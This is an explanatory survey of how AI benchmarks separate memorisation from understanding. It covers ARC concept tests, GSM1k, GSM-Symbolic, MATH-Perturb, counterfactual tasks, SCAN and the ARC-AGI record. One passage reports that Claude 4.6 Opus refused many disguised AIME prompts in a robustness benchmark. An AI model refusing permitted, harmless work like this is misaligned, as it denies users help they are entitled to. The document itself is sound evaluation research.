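Inversion was generally the easiest task, while definition and classification were the hardest. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since a program has to work on hundreds of examples and an inverted grid only has to work once. Models also tended to generate the simplest valid examples they could, so passing generation or inversion is weaker evidence that they fully grasp the rule.

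The team ran five models twice on the 400 public ARC training tasks, and on 50 new handmade tasks called P-ARC. Most ran at low reasoning effort.

| Model | Usual test, ARC | All five uses, ARC | Expected if independent | Usual test, P-ARC | All five uses, P-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 40% | 45% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 34% | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 20% | 17% | 2% |
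| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 30% | 64% | 8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 8% | 24% | 1% |

On the ARC tasks, requiring all five uses lowered the models' scores by 25 to 52 points and changed their ranking. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on the usual test but did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on all five uses.

The P-ARC scores of 1–8% are hard to interpret because no recruited group of people has taken the five-part test. The team kept a task if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it in the usual way, which shows only that the tasks can be solved. Some of the invalid pairs were also very plausible. GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of those based on human-made errors, compared with 3% of those that paired an input with the output from a different example. Some pairs marked invalid may also follow another rule that fits the demonstrations just as well.

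### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Requiring a model to pass five tests instead of one inevitably lowers its score. If it passes each test 85% of the time and the results are independent, it passes all five on only 44% of tasks ($0.85^5\approx 0.44$). A drop from 85% to 44% would then not be evidence that combining them is especially difficult.

The independence baseline in *PotARCin* applies this calculation to each model's actual pass rates. For GPT-5.4 on the ARC tasks, these were 73.6%, 83.8%, 77.2%, 84.0% and 85.1%, in the order of the list above, which gives a baseline of 34.0%. The model passed all five uses on 46.6% of tasks, and every other model also beat its baseline, on both sets of tasks. The fall is therefore smaller than independent failures would produce, and its size alone is no evidence that models represent a rule in contradictory ways.

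A model with a firm grasp of some rules and none of others would not score at the baseline. It would pass every use of a rule it had and fail every use of one it lacked, so its joint score would equal its score on each use. GPT-5.4's joint score could have been as high as 73.6%, the rate for its weakest use, but it was about 38 points below the model's score on the usual test. About 11 of those points arise because writing a program is harder than completing one grid, and the other 27 because the model failed different uses on different tasks.

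Chance accounts for part of those 27 points. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 tasks in its first run and 188 in its second, but on only 146 in both. To separate chance from real differences between the uses, the team took 20 tasks on which the model had passed all five and tested it repeatedly. Trying five different uses once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for trying a single use five times. The team concludes that variety finds more failures than repetition, but the support for this is slim. Repetition alone would have exposed most of the failures, and without the generation task the two rates are nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

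### When a model contradicts its own program

*PotARCin* also checks whether a model's program contradicts the same model's answers on classification, generation and inversion. For instance, if the model calls a pair valid, its program should turn that input into that output. The check includes only cases in which the program solved the demonstrations and the original test grid. On the ARC tasks, the program agreed with 99.1% of the model's correct answers but only 21.1% of its wrong ones. On P-ARC, the figures were 94.0% and 17.1%.

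Most of this contrast follows from the set-up, because a correct program must agree with correct answers and disagree with wrong ones. The informative part is the 21.1% of wrong answers that followed from the program, which must have had a fault that the demonstrations and test grid did not reveal. The other four fifths contradicted a program the model itself had written.

Wrong answers that contradicted a model's correct program were uncommon on the familiar ARC tasks but fairly common on the new P-ARC tasks. By the paper's counts, models with a correct program answered wrongly in about 9% of ARC comparisons, and wrong answers that contradicted the program made up about 7% of all ARC comparisons. On P-ARC, which had fewer than 900 comparisons, the figures were 24% and 20%.

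Not all of these errors show a lack of understanding. A computer runs the program without slips, but in the other uses the model has to apply the rule itself, cell by cell. Even a person who can explain long multiplication perfectly makes mistakes when doing it. The model may also have inferred a different rule the second time, since each use came in a new conversation. A tester could separate these explanations by including the model's correct program in the prompt for the other uses. Errors that remained would probably be slips in applying the rule, while errors that disappeared would suggest that the model had not consistently inferred the same rule.

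## Altered and newly written versions of known tests

Most tests are not organised by concept, and few come with a program for every rule, as the ARC tasks in *PotARCin* do. Testers can still look for memorisation by comparing a model's score on familiar items with its score on equally difficult counterparts it cannot have seen. A model that works out its answers should score about the same on both, while one that relies on stored examples should score lower on the new items.

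There are six common ways to make the counterpart. The table applies each to the same question: Tom has 12 apples and buys 5 bags of 4, so how many apples does he have? The answer is 32.

| Change | Altered item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Priya has 15 pears and buys 3 bags of 6. How many pears does she have? | 33 |
| Irrelevant fact | The original question, plus "Two of the apples are green." | 32 |
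| Different method | Tom has 12 apples. How many bags of 4 must he buy to have at least 50? | 10 |
| Changed rule | The original question, with all numbers in base 9 | 34 |
| Right option removed | Choose from 28, 36, 68 and "none of the others" | None of the others |
| Newly written item | A bus has 40 seats. After 13 people and 3 families of 5 sit down, how many seats are free? | 12 |

### A new test written to match an old one

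GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By 2024 the top models were getting more than 95% of its test problems right. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a new test, GSM1k, designed to find out how much of this was memorisation. People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from language models, and the team initially kept them private.

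The team matched GSM1k to GSM8K on the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers, then checked the match with human participants. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test was no harder for them.

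Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k. Most versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models showed a drop, but the leading models of the time showed almost none. The models that did worse had still learned some arithmetic. For example, Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the GSM8K test. Models that were more likely to generate it tended to have larger gaps, which suggests partial memorisation, but the relationship was loose. Developers can also produce a gap without training on the test, for example by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on GSM8K.

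### New numbers and irrelevant facts

Writing a new test is expensive, so *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. It tested 25 models on 50 versions of the 100-question set, each with the blanks filled in differently. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions fell in the upper part of the range of scores on the altered versions.

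Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. Part of their evidence was that a model's score varied from one version of the test to another. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. But a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would typically show a spread of about 18 points across 50 such tests. The variation shows that a model can get some versions of a question right and others wrong, but it doesn't show whether the errors come from pattern matching or ordinary slips.

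Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the open-weight models. They used a statistical model that allows for some templates being harder than others. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_t+\beta V+\delta\gamma.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ reflects how easy template $t$ is, and $V$ is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original. The last term accounts for the size of the numbers in the question. In it, $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the question's whole numbers, so a question containing 44 and 58 has $\gamma\approx3.4$, and one containing 440 and 580 has $\gamma\approx5.4$. If $\beta$ is clearly below zero, the model does worse on altered questions for some reason other than template difficulty or number size.

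Without the number term, only eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant gap. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, four of the eight gaps were no longer significant. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except learned patterns.

A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. With only 100 original questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about four points, so the comparison can easily miss a small drop in one model. Of the 25 models, 21 show a gap in the same direction, but this isn't conclusive because they all took the same 100 originals, and larger numbers in the altered questions would push all their scores in the same direction.

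Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy when they added an irrelevant fact to a question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65% on such questions. Showing the models eight worked examples of the same question without the extra fact did not generally restore their scores.

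Subtracting the five small kiwis is a mistake, because they still count toward the total. But school problems seldom include a number that the solver doesn't need, so a pupil used to this convention might assume that the five had to be used. To learn how much of the drop is specific to models, testers would have to give people the same questions.

### A different method or a different rule

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the method of solution unchanged. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had mathematically trained PhD students write two altered versions of 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. One version could be solved by the original method, while the other needed a different method even though its wording stayed close to the original.

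In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that they were sitting in a row. There are 120 possible trios and ten of them sit in a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered problem, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. For three people in a row, the middle person speaks second in two of the six possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

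OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the original problems, 95.0% of the altered problems that could be solved with the same method and 78.5% of those that needed a new one. The last group was harder by design, so the 16-point drop reflects difficulty as well as memorisation. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues read 20 of the model's errors and attributed about 40% to memorised methods. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 22% to 61%.

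Another approach keeps the procedure but changes a rule that people normally take for granted. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 such tasks, which they called counterfactual tasks. One is addition in base 9, where the solver carries at nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 48, the solver adds 5 and 8 to get thirteen, writes 4 and carries 1, which gives 84 instead of the usual 83.

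GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 98.2% of two-digit additions right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. To check whether it had misunderstood the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked it what number comes after a given one, and it answered 90% of these questions correctly. It judged whether chess openings were legal with 87.8% accuracy on a normal board. When knights and bishops had swapped places, its accuracy was 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%, although it always identified the pieces' starting positions correctly.

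Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the arithmetic results. Adding in base 8 is about as hard as adding in base 9, but GPT-4 scored higher in base 8 (60.2%), which is more common in computing. Wu and colleagues attribute such differences to how often a model has been exposed to each condition. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, the score in base 9 rose to 88.4%, against 99.9% in base 10. GPT-4 could therefore mostly add in base 9 once it was given examples, so the first result had understated its ability.

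### Removing the right answer

A program can alter multiple-choice questions in any subject by replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers", which then becomes correct. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made this change to MMLU, a public test covering 57 subjects, and to a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions. They ran both tests in English and Spanish.

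| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | Private test, original | Private test, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

In English, models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private test. Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the larger drop on MMLU as a sign of contamination, since the private questions had never been public. But memorisation of the private questions cannot explain the 50% drop on that test.

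Much of the drop in accuracy probably comes from the new option, "none of the others". GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model must have been avoiding that option. As the team notes, the option is common in real exams but seldom correct, and a model could have learned from its training data to avoid it. A model can also answer the altered item correctly without reasoning. If it had memorised "32" as the answer to the question about Tom's apples, it could choose "none of the others" because 32 was missing.

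The substitution can also make a question unsuitable, because in some questions the correct option is only the best of several reasonable ones. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* made the same change to 100 questions from a medical benchmark and kept 68 after a clinician checked them. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed only 53 of the 1,003 private questions as unsuitable.

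### Whether the gaps have closed

By 2025, leading models had mostly closed the gaps in scores for the simplest changes. These models did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K in 2024, and o1-mini scored no lower on altered MATH problems that could still be solved by the same method. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 variants of the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic, graded by how much each had changed. Of the four models tested, the stronger ones handled rewording, misspellings and odd layouts well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant sentences and padding, but the older GPT-4o mini struggled with them.

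All four models did badly on questions with an impossible premise, such as one in which Tom has 12 apples and eats 15 of them. They usually calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem. They were much better at noticing that a question lacked essential information. All four also fell below 80% of their normal accuracy when Golsefid added instructions that conflicted with the question. This weakness concerns which instruction a model obeys, so it provides little evidence about memorisation.

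In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a harder test of this kind. They disguised problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the text back and forth across a grid. Each prompt explained how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up well, while open-weight models lost up to 54% on average. Claude 4.6 Opus did badly because it refused many of the prompts, so its low score is not evidence of weak mathematical ability.

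These results show that the strongest models can handle unfamiliar formats, but they are poor evidence against memorisation. The numbers and the answer stay the same, so a model that recognises the original problem despite the new format can still recall the answer.

Changed facts remain a problem for at least some recent models. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) compares models' answers from an ordinary database with their answers from one containing false entries. An entry might put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model has to go by the table. GPT-5.4-Mini showed no gap when it only had to look up one cell, but the gap was 10 points on questions that combined more information and 19 points on the hardest ones. It could read the false entry correctly, so the trouble arose when it had to use that entry in a longer chain of reasoning. Stronger models did better but still had a gap.

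### When a gap is evidence of memorisation

An altered item can be harder than the original, break a convention or be ambiguous, and each of these would lower the score of a solver that had memorised nothing. Giving both versions to people helps to separate these causes from memorisation. If $A$ is the model's accuracy and $H$ is people's, the part of the gap that people do not share is

$$(A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{new}})-(H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}}).$$

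Suppose a model's score falls from 95% on the original test to 75% on the altered version. If people's scores fall from 90% to 88%, greater difficulty explains only 2 of the model's 20 points, and memorisation is a plausible explanation for the other 18. If people's scores fall from 90% to 70%, greater difficulty explains the model's whole drop. This comparison works best when the people have not practised the original items and have enough time. Wu and colleagues expect that people could also do worse under unfamiliar rules if they were rushed, but they did not test any people.

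A dispute about letter puzzles shows why even a comparison with people may not be enough. In these puzzles, "a b c" becomes "a b d", and the solver has to change "i j k" in the same way, to "i j l". *Response* (2023) replied to an earlier claim that GPT-3 could solve such puzzles by analogy. It used unusual versions of the puzzles, and people's scores to confirm that these were valid. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes further tests of people and GPT models, some with a shuffled alphabet. If the alphabet begins q, f, m, t, b, then "q f m" becomes "q f t", and "f m t" becomes "f m b".

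Defenders of the original claim replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that puzzles with a shuffled alphabet also require counting positions, which is hard for language models. When GPT-4 could run code to count, it solved these puzzles about as well as people. Human scores would not have revealed this extra demand, because people count short distances easily. Testers have to check what makes an item hard for the model as well as for people, as they do with difficulty grades.

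Human scores can also reveal faulty items. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports altered problems that a model got wrong with all three methods tested, and proposes giving them to people to check whether the wording is ambiguous.

Without human scores, testers can sometimes compare items the model is likely to have seen with items it is less likely to have seen. *MATH-Perturb* took its originals from both the training set and the test set of MATH. MetaMath-13B, an open model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the originals from the training set but only 7.3% of their same-method variants. On problems from the test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the variants. Because the students made both sets of variants in the same way, a drop in only one set is easier to explain by memorised training problems than by added difficulty.

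If the training data is open, researchers can search it for the source of an error. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, studied OLMo 2, a model whose training text anyone can search. Its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6% when GSM8K problems were rewritten with longer numbers, decimals or base-2 numbers. These changes also make the arithmetic harder, so the size of the drop alone is weak evidence of memorisation.

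The team therefore examined individual words and numbers in the model's reasoning. One measure checks whether the model's most likely continuations were also the ones that most often followed the same words in its training text. When asked how many times a fruit appeared in a list, the model wrote "appearing 5 times", although the answer was six. "Appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training text, and the measure was high at that point. This is still a correlation, but it links the error to a particular pattern, which a gap in scores cannot do.

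### What the absence of a gap leaves open

A model may do equally well on both versions because it also trained on near-copies of the altered items, especially if they have been public for years. Or it may have seen the original test and still learned to solve such problems. Zhang and colleagues think this is likely for Mistral Large, the only Mistral model without a gap between its two scores, since the company is unlikely to have removed GSM8K from only that model's training data.

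The test may be too small to detect a difference. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) compared 50 published questions with 50 new ones. If a model's true score in one language were 90% on both sets, and the questions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be six percentage points, so a real gap of ten points could go unnoticed. The study used equivalence tests, which check whether a gap is smaller than a limit set in advance. This is a better basis for claiming there is no gap than failing to find one.

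Even a large and precise test covers only the kinds of change it contains. Without the remark about small fruit, Oliver's total is always three times Friday's number plus Saturday's, or $3a+b$. A model that has trained on many versions of this question could learn that formula and get all 50 variants right without understanding what the numbers stand for. It would fail if the question asked how many more kiwis Oliver picked on Sunday than on Saturday, which is $2a-b$. Because the 50 variants share a template, they give little more evidence of understanding than a single item would.

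Template variants therefore test whether a model has learned the template rather than the idea that a concept group tests. A tester can also combine the two methods by altering each item in a concept group to check whether the model's success on that item depended on having seen it before.

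## What can be held out, and the record of the ARC-AGI tests

Changing the number of apples Tom has in a word problem withholds almost nothing from a model that already knows the template. Testers can hold out much more, up to an entire kind of problem, and a good score then supports a stronger claim of understanding.

### From single items to whole kinds of problem

The table lists five things a tester can hold out, with puzzles about "inside and outside" as the example.

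| Held out | What the model never meets in training | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Single items | The particular grids in the test | It has not just stored those grids with their answers |
| Whole templates | Any puzzle about recolouring what is inside a frame | Its method is not tied to one sort of puzzle |
| Combinations of known concepts | Any puzzle about counting what is inside a frame, though it meets other puzzles about containment and about counting | It can put two ideas together |
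| Whole concepts | Anything about containment | It can work out the idea from the demonstrations |
| The kind of problem | Any grid puzzle | Ideas it learned elsewhere carry over to an unfamiliar setting |

Each row usually withholds more than the one above. The last row is a partial exception, because a model that was never trained on grid puzzles may still have been trained on a lot of text about containment.

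Failure gets harder to interpret towards the bottom of the table. If a model solves the puzzles it trained on but fails on new grids for the same puzzles, it probably stored the answers. If it fails at an entirely new kind of problem, it may only have misread the format. Success means little unless the tester knows what was in the training data, which is easy to control for a small network trained from scratch but very hard to check for a commercial model.

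### Holding out combinations

The best-known test of withheld combinations is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). It consists of 20,910 commands in a tiny artificial version of English, each paired with the sequence of actions it calls for. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "walk twice and jump" becomes WALK WALK JUMP. A small grammar generates all the commands, so Lake and Baroni could decide exactly which combinations a network would see. They used recurrent networks, a standard design for translation at the time, and trained them from scratch.

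When Lake and Baroni held out a random fifth of the commands, a network got 99.8% of them right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, and on the other verbs in every combination, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". On commands like "jump twice", the best network got 1.2% right. A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean would have no trouble with "jump twice". Lake and Baroni also tested networks on longer answers, training them on sequences of up to 22 actions and testing them on sequences of 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%.

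The result depended on what else was in the training data. When "turn left" was the command that appeared only on its own in training, the best network scored 90.3% on commands that combined it with other words. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the action of turning left also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had already been trained to produce it in longer sequences.

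Later systems have largely solved SCAN. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues reported in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that a version of GPT-3 got at least 99% right on every split, including the one by length. Their prompts contained 14 worked examples and had the model break each command into shorter ones. But the model had trained on a large part of the web, where "jump" and "twice" are ordinary words and SCAN had been public for years, so the combinations were no longer really withheld.

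Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a network trained from scratch. They trained it on a long series of small tasks in which the words changed meaning each time, so it had to work out the meanings from a few examples. After this training, it got fewer than 1% of the "jump" combinations wrong but failed every item in the split by length. The network could learn to combine words in new ways with enough practice at that kind of task, but the skill did not extend to something it hadn't practised.

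### Whether "inside" can be held out

Nobody can realistically withhold the concept of "inside" from a model trained on the web. Filtering out the word would not be enough, because "the letter was in the drawer" expresses the same idea, as do floor plans, mazes and programs that check whether a point lies within a shape. But a tester can withhold the use of the concept in a particular setting, such as coloured grids with an irregular border and an instruction to extract objects. The model has almost certainly met the concept itself, so if it fails, it more likely couldn't apply the concept in that setting.

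The ARC tests have this limit by design. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the public training tasks are meant to expose solvers to all the basic knowledge the private tasks need, including elementary topology. What is held out is therefore the rules, which combine familiar ideas in new ways. Inventing a concept would not remove the limit. For example, a designer could call a cell "active" if its row has more red cells than its column. Training text is unlikely to mention this concept, but a solver could still build it from counting and comparing.

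Small networks trained from scratch are the exception. Chollet and colleagues describe one called CompressARC, which has only 76,000 adjustable weights and trains only on the puzzle it is about to solve. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Its designers built in some assumptions, for example that swapping two colours should make no difference to a rule, but a fifth of the tasks in the original test evidently need no practice on other puzzles.

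### Private tasks in the first two tests

The ARC tests are the longest-running trial of private test items in AI, and they use two levels of secrecy. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 fully private ones. The organisers use the semi-private tasks to test commercial models. They have to send these tasks through the servers of the company that runs the model, so the company could in principle keep them. The fully private tasks are for contests, in which entrants submit a program and never see the tasks. The organisers count a record only if it was achieved on one of these two sets.

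| Year | Solver | Test and set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best contest entry | ARC-AGI-1, private | 21% |
| 2024 | Best contest entry | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% |
| 2025 | Best contest entry | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24% |
| 2026 | Best contest entry | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91% |
| 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 98.5% |
| 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 95.8% |

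The scores for GPT-6.2 come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of model scores. Ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that is probably the practical ceiling, perhaps because a few tasks are ambiguous. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest contest results, which came out on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model initiative won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% mark that the organisers had set for their main prize.

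The entrants had no access to the private set, so leaked tasks can't explain the contest scores. But the organisers argue that both tests had already lost much of their value as measures of generalisation before these results.

### Practising on masses of similar tasks

The organisers argue that if the public and private tasks come from the same source, and so resemble each other, a developer who cannot get the private tasks can still produce many similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. A model writes new tasks in the ARC style and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this cycle can yield millions of tasks, which the foundation calls a dense sampling of the task space.

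The generator behind ConceptARC-100 gives a sense of what "dense" means. Its 20 families of layouts, 15 of selectors and 28 of actions make at most

$$20\times15\times28=8{,}400$$

combinations of families. A million generated tasks would cover each combination about 119 times on average. A private task built from the same families might have a grid that nobody had ever seen, but the model would have practised its combination of parts many times. In terms of the ladder, such a set holds out single items and very little else.

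Contest entrants use this method openly. The 2025 winners, a team from NVIDIA, relied heavily on generated tasks and also fine-tuned their model on each test task's demonstrations before answering. They scored 24%, so this kind of practice helped in 2025 but was far from sufficient.

The organisers believe that something similar happened to the leading commercial models, by accident or on purpose. Their main evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in which the prompt gave the grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches the colour code that ARC uses to display its grids.

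The remark is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material. Even with the ten colours given, a random guess would match two digits to the right colours only once in 90 tries. But the remark is weak evidence that Google trained the model on generated tasks, or that familiarity with ARC raised its score. The public tasks and the colour code have been on the web since 2019, in papers, program code and discussions, so any model trained on the web could have picked them up. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't help to work out a task's rule. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate and can't measure how much it helped.

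GPT-5.2 lost 14 points when Beger and colleagues swapped the digits for other symbols. This drop is only a partial measure of the benefit of practice, because it leaves out the benefit of having practised the rules themselves, which stay the same whatever the symbols.

In ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score similarly on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but on the newer interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 they score 72.4% and 2.6%. The list doesn't give the set-up for each ARC-AGI-3 score, and differences in set-up may account for part of the gap. Even so, a model can clearly do well on ARC-AGI-2 without having an ability that carries over to interactive games.

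### Private games unlike the public ones

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with turn-based games and also changes what stays private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The standard prompt tells the model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

Of these 135 games, or environments, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. This reverses the balance in ARC-AGI-2, which had roughly ten public tasks for each private one. The foundation also deliberately made the private games harder and gave them mechanics (the rules by which things move and interact) that overlap little with those of the public games. A developer who practises on the public games, or on copies of them, should gain much less than before.

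A drawback of the change is that a higher public score no longer suggests, as it did with ARC-AGI-2, that the model had seen the items. The public games are easier, so any model should do better on them.

To keep the games different from each other, the designers used a check based on the length of programs. Let $L(A)$ and $L(B)$ be the lengths of two programs, one that solves game $A$ and one that solves game $B$, and let $L(A,B)$ be the length of a single program that solves both. They considered the games too similar if the joint program was at least 50% shorter than the other two put together:

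$$L(A,B)\le\tfrac12\big(L(A)+L(B)\big).$$

Suppose solving each game takes a 200-line program. If one 200-line program solves both, the games are too similar. If solving both takes a 300-line program, the games pass, even though half of each solution is shared.

This standard is lenient. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so if the separate programs are as short as possible, the joint program can't be shorter than either. A pair then fails only when one program handles both games with nothing added. The check catches disguised copies of the same game but lets through games that have much in common, so the private set's unfamiliarity depends mostly on the designers' judgement.

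### How a level is scored

Scores in ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many actions a player needs as well as on whether it finishes. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of actions the model took, the score for the level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a limit slightly above 100%. Thinking is free, because only moves that act on the game count. If people need 20 actions and the model takes 40, it scores $(20/40)^2=25\%$. The organisers stop a model after five times the human number of actions, at which point finishing the level would earn only about 4%.

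Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5 out of a total of 15. A model that takes twice as many actions as people on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth scores

$$0.25\times\frac{1+2+3+4}{15}\approx 17\%$$

for that game, although it completed four levels out of five. The total is the average over all games.

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. This excludes people who gave up, so a score of 100% means matching a typical successful player, which is more than a typical player manages. The original baseline was even stricter, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes it as the result of the second-best of ten first-time players.

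### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models under the revised baseline, at 0.5%. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game at human speed would score about 6.7%, so these models were mostly failing even the introductory levels or passing them very slowly.

Two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their games on the public set. The models often mistook an unfamiliar game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing the wrong rules. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level even though it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered. Finishing one level is therefore poor evidence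 that a model has grasped a game, so the heavier weight on later levels makes sense.

Scores rose steeply in the summer. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard set-up and 99.9% with a set-up that uses OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

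The two set-ups carry different information from one move to the next. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, which the organisers call the provider adapter, keeps the model's earlier reasoning available and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

| Model | Standard set-up | With its provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
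| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's list doesn't give the set-up used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the scores it gives for the two Astra models and Gemini 4 Argon are all adapter scores.

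Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues that the 99.9% came from the software around the model (the harness). With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best standard score. Constantin also notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other set-up. That objection is right, but the main claim goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kind of memory features, so most of the difference between the two models under comparable conditions must come from the models themselves.

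What the software contributes also matters. Before launch, the organisers tested a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on a few public games. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness on a variant of one game, up from zero without it, but scored zero on another game either way. The strategies people had worked out for some games did not work on the other. The provider adapter contains only memory and no strategies. According to The Decoder, Chollet makes the same distinction, accepting general settings open to every user and rejecting software made for the benchmark.

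People who took the test could remember their earlier moves without writing notes, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The standard set-up puts every company's model under the same conditions, but it also tests how well a model takes notes.

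### What is known about the training

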